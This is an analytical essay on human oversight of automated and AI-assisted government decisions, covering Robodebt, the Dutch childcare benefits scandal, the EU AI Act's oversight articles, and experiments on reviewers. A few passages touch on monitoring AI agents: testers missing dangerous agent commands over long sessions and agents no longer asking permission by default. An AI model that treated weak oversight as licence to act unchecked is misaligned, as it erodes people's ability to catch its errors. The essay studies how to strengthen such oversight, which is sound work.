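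Having an officer approve each debt would not have fixed this. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, which also relied on tax data to raise a debt when somebody failed to respond. An officer who followed that rule would have sent the woman in the example the same false demand. The older reviews protected people because officers found out when each person had worked.

### Five years of warnings

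People inside the government knew about the problem before the first letter went out.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law | Officials leave averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet, which says that no new law is necessary |
| December 2016 and January 2017 | Newspapers report false debts and a suicide, and a national welfare body explains the errors to the minister | Ministers attack the critics and insist that the system has not changed |
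| While the scheme runs | Members of an appeals tribunal cancel debts because averaging cannot prove them | The department corrects those cases and otherwise ignores the rulings |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for averaging in a case before the Federal Court | The department recalculates that person's debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and asks for a further opinion |
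| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government settles the next court case and stops raising debts by averaging alone in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, could have ended the scheme in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave his office a new legal opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law or court ruling. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 opinion and said that the scheme had since changed to let people correct the tax data, although that had always been part of the plan.

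The Ombudsman chose not to question whether the scheme was legal, and reported in April 2017 that the scheme raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers and officials then cited his report as proof that everything was in order. This is a clear case of what Green feared, that weak oversight would make a faulty system look legitimate, though the oversight here was the Ombudsman's, since no reviewer was checking individual debts.

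Tribunal members who understood the law had even less effect. Nobody published their first-level rulings, so one person's successful appeal didn't help others. The debt notices also didn't explain the calculation, which made it hard for people to know they had grounds to appeal.

### The bill and the blame

The Australian government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the whole package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, robodebt victims received about $112 million from a first settlement in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another $475 million in June 2026. SBS reports that some victims died by suicide, and that about 125,000 people will share the second settlement, an average of $3,800 each.

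It took five years from the first legal warning to stop the scheme, and more than a decade from its launch to agree on compensation. Finding out who was responsible took nearly as long. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body, which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that the body's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy took over.

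The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. One official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. The prospect of punishment, which is one argument for leaving decisions with people, does not seem to have made the many people responsible for Robodebt careful.

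Robodebt's averaging rule was simple division, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* is right that the scheme was not technically AI. Some commentators still describe it as AI, including Sanders (2023) in *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*. The lawyer sums up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Australian Government drew a similar lesson and promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services", but the Dutch had kept humans in the loop throughout.

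### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a model to score childcare benefit claims for risk of error. Officials reviewed high-scoring claims by hand, but could not see the reasons for the scores. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Most came from low-income families, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately.

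The model took into account whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen and gave foreigners higher risk scores, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). A reviewer might easily have thought the results proved the model right. Suppose there are 10,000 foreign and 10,000 Dutch claimants, and each group has mistakes in 5 per cent of its claims. If the model sends officials 2,000 foreign claims and 200 Dutch ones, they will find about 100 mistakes in the foreign claims and 10 in the Dutch ones. An official who saw only those totals would conclude that foreigners made ten times as many mistakes.

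Much of the harm came from the penalties. Under a strict reading of the law, a family that could not account for a small part of its childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid €300 of its own share could owe the full €10,000. An official who never made a factual error would still have ruined families, because many of the harmful decisions were correct under the rule. For the same reason, measuring how many errors reviewers catch would not show whether the rule was fair.

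The courts were slow to help. Verfassungsblog (2021) reports that the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, began to require proportionate repayments only in 2019, after years of applying the law strictly. Mark Rutte's government fell about a year and a half later. The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, found serious and systemic shortcomings involving every branch of government, but it also judged that the country's legal safeguards "eventually" worked (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands*, 2021).

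Removing officers from Robodebt let a bad averaging rule reach far more people and ended the inquiries that would have exposed it. In the Netherlands, officers stayed and applied a harsh repayment rule to families that a biased model had picked out. Australian tribunal members often reached the right answer on appeal but the department ignored them, whereas the top Dutch court upheld the wrong approach. A requirement for human approval would not have addressed either country's rule.

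### Language models in parliament and the courts

A single payslip could show that a Robodebt calculation was wrong. Governments now use language models for work that is much harder to check. Dunn reports in *The silent coup* (2026) that an act of the British parliament contains text from a language model, and that the officials involved decided not to publicise it. The government also used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in its 2025 Spending Review. Some MPs have read out speeches that begin "I rise to speak", a phrase from the US Congress that chatbots often use.

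Dunn relies largely on unnamed officials, and a law isn't bad just because a machine drafted some of it. A bill also has hundreds of humans in the loop, since ministers approve it and both houses of parliament can amend it, but they protect against errors only if some of them read it independently. If the model that drafts a bill leaves out an exemption for carers, and MPs read a summary by a model that tends to miss the same things, hundreds of people could vote for the bill without noticing.

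Simon Case, who ran the civil service until late 2024, asked Dunn why anyone would resist a technology that could "save vast amounts of time". The linguist Emily Bender gave one answer, "Writing is thinking", and warned that a court case decades later might depend on a single word. Case's argument seems stronger for routine provisions that copy existing ones, and Bender's for anything new.

Automated analysis can also give ministers an independent source of advice. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who controlled every document ministers saw. In 2020 Downing Street set up a data science team that reported to ministers directly, so that its figures could disprove a senior official's claims. A group of advisers is more reliable when its members draw on different sources, but this benefit disappears if the official and the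 data team both ask the same chatbot.

Judges have also begun to consult chatbots. In 2023 a Colombian judge became the first to publicly use one in making a ruling, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*. The following year Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, began asking AI for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. The essay accepts this when independent judges choose their own tools, but warns against one company's product dominating the courts.

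A judge who publishes the question and the chatbot's answer gives the losing side something to challenge on appeal. But judges may have no duty to reveal that they used AI. A litigant who wasn't told could still appeal but, like the people who received unexplained Robodebt notices, would have no way of knowing what had gone wrong.

### Checking an analysis without redoing it

Police forces want to use language models to summarise evidence, sort reports and draft assessments. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review of such work is incoherent. An older, specialised tool gives an officer a score to weigh against other knowledge of the case, but a general-purpose model writes the analysis that the officer would have written. To find a mistake, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out, in which case the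 model has saved no time.

The argument is strongest for things the model leaves out. Suppose a model turns a 300-page case file into a two-page summary with 20 factual claims, each with a page reference. An officer could check all 20 in perhaps half an hour. But if page 212 records a threat to a child and the summary omits it, the officer can discover that only by reading the file. Review can still save time where an omission would do little harm, because false statements are often quick to check even though omissions rarely are.

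A police force could also ask officers to redo a random 5 per cent of the summaries from scratch to roughly estimate how often the model fails. This would not help a child whose case fell outside the sample. Relins and Birks would add that two good officers may disagree about what a summary should include, so there is no fixed standard for counting errors.

Relins and Birks are too generous to the older tools, because human review was already failing before general-purpose models arrived. Durham's officers had a simple risk score and plenty of other information, and still frequently followed the score. The Dutch model also produced a score for officials to weigh. General-purpose models probably make review harder, since they can justify a wrong conclusion in convincing prose. Relins and Birks cite an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in which methods that made models more persuasive also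 made them less accurate.

A rule that requires closer checks only for high-stakes decisions may not help much either, because a summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. Relins and Birks want police forces to prefer specialised tools and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have tested them on police work. Their argument mostly leaves out a drawback of the pause, which is that overworked officers also miss details deep in long files.

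### Forecast savings and measured ones

Dunn reports that the Tony Blair Institute forecast in 2024 that AI could save Britain £37 billion a year, and that a minister later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot", which was also a forecast. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the government, had warned that finding out whether such savings existed would mean ripping up and rebuilding parts of the state.

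Robodebt also began with a forecast that the first 866,857 reviews would bring in $1.1 billion before costs, but the department had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The online system worked so badly that the department needed many temporary workers to deal with enquiries. It had launched the system nationally without properly evaluating its trials, and had scheduled user testing of the online screens for the year after the launch.

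In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a much more careful public test, radiologists using AI detected more cancers without raising more false alarms. A health service that adopts AI on this evidence has good reason to expect better decisions.

Australia's older data-matching may also have worked. Computers found the mismatches, and officers investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already recovered most of the money overpaid in each year. The Dutch model also selected cases for officials to investigate, so this division of labour does not guarantee good results. Australian officers could settle an innocent mismatch with a phone call, while a Dutch family could lose a year's benefit over a small mistake.

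In January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a six-state trial with riskier incentives. It pays companies to use AI to identify wasteful treatments before doctors provide them, and a clinician must review each refusal. Because the companies earn money when they prevent spending, if clinicians rarely reverse the AI's refusals, that could mean either that the AI is accurate or that nobody has a reason to disagree with it. Patients' later health would be a better measure of whether the refusals were right.

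### From a welfare office to a catastrophe

In Robodebt, the state failed more than the software did. The averaging formula worked as officials had designed it, and they kept using it after lawyers, journalists and tribunal members had explained the mistake. Runciman warns that when the gamble fails, people get stupider and the state gets more dangerous. In this case, the state became more dangerous even though some people working inside it still understood the problem.

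If an excellent AI had told the department in 2015 that averaging was unlawful, it would have repeated what the lawyers had said the year before. Officials who were willing to mislead Cabinet and the Ombudsman could have ignored the AI as well. This weakens the hope that better advice will make governments wiser. The Swedish trial supports the view that machines can improve public decisions, at least where an organisation wants the right answer and can later check whether it got it.

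None of these failures was a civilisation-wide catastrophe, but parts of the pattern could recur on that scale. Automation let one mistake reach nearly 100,000 people within about five months of the full launch, and a faulty system for closing borders or allocating vaccines could spread its errors as fast. Watchdogs would also still depend on information from the organisations they investigate. That problem is worse in defence, where secrecy laws would keep most journalists and tribunals from seeing the evidence.

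The indifference seen in Robodebt might not extend to nuclear war. Robodebt's victims were poor, and Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, blamed politicians on both sides for anti-welfare rhetoric that she called "easy populism". Leaders have much stronger personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war, because it could kill them and their families. In 1979 American officers looked for independent evidence within minutes, whereas the Australian government took years to accept the evidence it already had.

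The ways these mistakes were corrected would not work for a missile launch either. Court cases led the Australian government to stop averaging incomes and refund the money, and the top Dutch court eventually gave up its strict reading of the law. Courts and refunds can help only if the country survives the mistake. Journalists could also see the pattern in Robodebt because they had hundreds of similar letters to compare, but a single decision to launch missiles leaves no series of smaller errors to learn from.

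A slow catastrophe would look more like Robodebt. If governments gradually handed decisions about income, policing and detention to machines, each wrong decision might harm only one family, and the first people to notice would usually have the least influence. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice. His paper *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* concludes that Australia's reforms since the scandal protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems. Holmes wrote that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the will of the government of the day.

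## Which arrangements make human judgement count

A government determined to prevent another Robodebt would still have to decide how its officials should check a computer's recommendations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many of them checked every answer anyway and found it ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they worked out where the AI tended to go wrong and looked for undeserved points there, or concentrated on borderline cases. These findings describe how the work felt and do not show that either method catches more errors.

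### An impossible job or a badly designed one

Some critics think that no design could make human monitoring of a computer's decisions effective. Bainbridge, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, called it "an impossible task". An organisation installs a computer because the computer decides better than the operator, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If this is right, better screens and shorter shifts will not help much.

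People can often check an answer without following the reasoning behind it. A payslip can disprove a welfare debt even if nobody at the office understands the software. Review becomes unworkable when the only way to check the answer is to retrace the machine's reasoning or redo all the work. For example, someone checking a model's summary of a police file for omissions has to read the whole file. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different kinds of review.

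Where a second route exists, a reviewer needs five things to use it: independent evidence, time, skill, authority to stop the action, and no reward for approving. The list is close to one by Sterz and colleagues, which the EDPS adopts with small changes. Lacking any one can make the others useless. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too many cases and too little training. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from their superiors. An adviser who knew a job seeker well and saw that the algorithm was wrong might still have been unable to change the result.

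### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these conditions for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. It divides the duties between providers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, halt the system with a stop button or similar control, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border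 control and asylum, though, where a false match can do great harm.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, and stop using the system if they have reason to think it is dangerous. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to the officer with the targeting system.

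None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs a system in early 2027 could have more than three years before Article 14 affects it. The regulation attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also weakens a separate duty on training, so that employers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

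### Twelve doubtful assumptions

In its 2025 report, the EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed, each with an example. This section compares six of them with the two articles.

| Assumption | Example | What Articles 14 and 26 require |
|---|---|---|
| The system will hand difficult cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker sometimes missed serious conditions such as heart attacks | Reviewers must be able to detect anomalies, but the system need not hand anything over |
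| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change how the regulator used it | Deployers must give reviewers authority |
| People and machines make up for each other's weaknesses | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down, and two planes crashed | Reviewers must be able to override the system and stop it |
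| Explanations help reviewers spot errors | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong advice on antidepressants did more harm when it came with a simple explanation | Reviewers must be able to interpret the output |
| Reviewers can make up for a faulty system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it | Oversight is an addition to the Act's other safety requirements |
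| Reviewers want to prevent harm | In experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, people put their employer's interests before fairness | Neither article mentions incentives |

The Act deals fairly well with authority but does not address rewards. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure one, which leaves standards, regulators and courts to define "effectively".

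The examples are failures chosen to illustrate a point, so they don't show how often each assumption holds. People and machines do sometimes make up for each other's weaknesses, as Vaccaro and colleagues found in cases where people were more accurate than the machine. The Robodebt example also fits badly. The EDPS says staff approved debt notices without proper review because managers wanted volume, but the department had removed officers from the scheme's largest phase, so better-motivated staff would have had no notices to review in that phase.

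### Justifying the system before relying on reviewers

Green thinks a promise of human review can make a bad algorithm look acceptable, so he proposes two steps that an agency must complete before adopting any algorithm. It must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight will work. The public must then be able to review that justification, and a democratic process must approve it. Article 14 requires a provider to make oversight possible, but it doesn't require anyone to show beforehand that real reviewers catch enough errors.

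Under the proposal, the department behind Robodebt would have had to publish its case for averaging people's incomes, and an outsider like Peter Whiteford could have pointed out the flaw before the first letter went out. But officials who misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman might have misled a public review too, so publication helps only if outsiders can check the evidence themselves.

Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, recommends designing oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be incompetent or biased. His principles include limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person, a right to challenge decisions in court, and publication of test results. The EDPS endorses public evaluation and approval before deployment. It adds that some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should not be used, no matter how good the reviewers are.

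Justification is also slow. Pahlka's account of four-year consultations suggests how long the delays could be if every minor tool needed it, so an agency could reserve the full procedure for systems that take away money, liberty or care.

### Deciding before the machine does

Article 14 relies partly on reviewers being aware of automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research suggesting that, in medicine, prompts at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases. The paper tests whether such prompts also work when people make decisions with AI.

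The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In some versions of the task, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In others, participants saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Those who decided first could then revise their answer. Another version had no AI.

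| | Suggestion shown at once | Prompts that force reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, which suggests that design matters. But people who never saw the AI did much better on the same meals, so the prompts undid less than half of the damage from seeing it.

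The prompts also failed to improve these amateurs' overall results, and mainly changed which mistakes they made. People corrected more of the AI's errors but scored about the same, so they must have done worse where the AI was right. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient in about 67 per cent of those cases with the prompts and 72 per cent without. That gap may be due to chance, but a prompt that encourages doubt could easily make people reject more of the AI's correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones. The AI alone would have scored 75 per cent overall.

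Participants rated the prompts as more complex than the simpler designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. The share who got the whole answer right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy hard thinking, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off, and warns that too much disruption can overload people and make them perform worse.

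The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people would learn to click through the prompts. It also found no significant difference between deciding first, waiting and asking, so it gives no reason to prefer recording one's own judgement first, but there are other reasons to do so. The physicians studied by Zöller and colleagues, who had knowledge the language models lacked, had answered without seeing the models' diagnoses. A written first answer also lets an office see how often its officials abandon a correct view after seeing a different answer from the machine.

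### Planted errors, practice and second reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues collect many other remedies from research on automation. They did not test these remedies, and the evidence for most is indirect. They recommend using several together, partly because some, such as breaks and planted errors, still work when a reviewer's judgement has worsened.

Airports already use software that plants fictional weapons in X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells screeners straight away whether they caught them. This measures the catch rate and gives screeners something to find, which may keep them alert for real weapons. An office that plants 50 errors in the same way and sees 30 caught can conclude that its catch rate is probably between 45 and 75 per cent, which is precise enough to distinguish a working safeguard from a sham. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break or retraining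 after a run of misses. They also warn that managers could use the figures for workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones.

Two studies designed for other purposes give some support to rotation and practice without AI, though neither tested a rotation schedule. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is a reason to keep sessions short. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss of skill, which suggests that periods of unaided work could preserve skills.

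A second reviewer helps most when they work separately from the first. Suppose each of two officials catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of right decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can block a decision, together they catch 84 per cent of errors, but wrong overrides nearly double to 5.9 per cent. If both must agree to block it, wrong overrides almost disappear, but they catch only 36 per cent of errors. An office that cuts off people's income should let either official block a cut-off. But if the second official sees that the first has approved and usually goes along, catching only a fifth of the errors the first missed, the pair catches 68 per cent. That improvement may not justify a second salary.

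The second reviewer should also gain nothing from approving the system's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the people who oversee a system from those who benefit when that output is approved, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

### Limits and second chances

An organisation can reduce its dependence on reviewers by restricting what the system may do. A benefits system could be allowed to request a missing document or pay an undisputed claim, but not to stop a payment. If such limits cut the decisions an official must approve from 200 a day to 10, the official can give each one 20 times as much attention. Automatic checks also aren't affected by fatigue, and both Anthropic's check on commands and the Therac-20's independent circuits stopped dangerous actions that people had let through. But people can only set limits against dangers they foresee,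 so human judgement is still needed for the cases nobody foresaw.

Making actions reversible limits the harm from errors that get through. A government can recall bombers but not missiles, so sending bombers leaves time to discover that a warning of attack was false. But errors have to be reversed quickly. Australia refunded Robodebt's victims, but by then some had died. An office that reviews only a sample of decisions after they take effect has a similar problem, because it may never correct mistakes in the cases it doesn't review. The EDPS suggests reviewing a larger share of decisions where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

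### One benefit cut-off, two arrangements

A benefits office's system might recommend stopping a cleaner's housing benefit because her employer's payroll office reported another worker's wages under her tax number.

In a weak arrangement, the human in the loop is an official who sees the cleaner's name, the words "stop payment" and a confidence score of 94 per cent. The official has a target of 40 cases an hour, which allows 90 seconds for each. Approving takes one click, while rejecting requires a written explanation and a manager's signature. The official approves, the payment stops that night, and the cleaner gets a letter saying her circumstances have changed.

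In a strong arrangement, the official first sees the wage report and the cleaner's own payslips, without the recommendation. The two don't match, so the official phones her, learns about the mistake and records a decision to keep paying. The recommendation appears only after that. Because it differs from the official's decision, a second official examines the file without knowing which answer came from the machine. Approving and rejecting take the same effort, and neither official has a savings target. If they had got it wrong, the cleaner would have received a letter showing the disputed wages and had two weeks to object while the payments continued.

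Suppose the system recommends 1,000 cut-offs, of which 100 are wrong. If officials catch 10 per cent of the wrong ones in the weak arrangement and 70 per cent in the strong one, they let through 90 wrongful cut-offs in the weak arrangement and 30 in the strong one. If half of those 30 people object in time, the other 15 wrongly lose their benefit.

The strong arrangement costs more. If each case takes 30 minutes, the office needs 500 hours of work instead of 25. At €30 an hour, the extra work costs €14,250, or about €240 for each additional error the officials catch. The notice period is far more expensive. Paying €100 a week for two more weeks to the 900 people who are not entitled costs €180,000, or €12,000 for each of the 15 people it protects, before subtracting any money the office recovers. A sensible office might spend the money on phone calls and use the notice period only for people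 it couldn't reach.

Neither arrangement would help if the rule itself were unlawful, as it was in Robodebt. Green's justification step is meant to catch that problem.

### Delay, competition and paperwork

Careful review also takes time, and delay can do harm. Two weeks of checks before a benefits office stops a payment will protect the claimant, but the same delay before a first payment could leave a family without food. The office can therefore check slowly before stopping payments and quickly before starting them. A missile-defence crew has no similarly safe option, because people may die whether it waits or fires.

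Competition is harder to deal with, because a company whose AI agent keeps stopping to ask may lose customers to one whose agent doesn't, especially if people dislike the prompts that help them most. Claude Code no longer asks for each permission by default. Armies that fear a faster enemy are under similar pressure. A law that binds every competitor would remove much of the disadvantage. But the EU has postponed its own law, citing a heavier burden on companies than it expected, and that law can't bind foreign armies.

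Laws that require human oversight can also produce paperwork instead. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies preparing for Article 26 often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight. FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, raises the same concern about American agencies, including those that administer benefits. A reviewer there may meet a human-in-the-loop requirement without the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system.

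Regulators could ask for results instead, by requiring each office to publish its catch rate. An office that chose its own test cases might plant errors that anybody would notice, so the regulator would have to choose the cases and keep them secret. The regulator would also need the rate of wrong overrides, because an official who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect catch rate.
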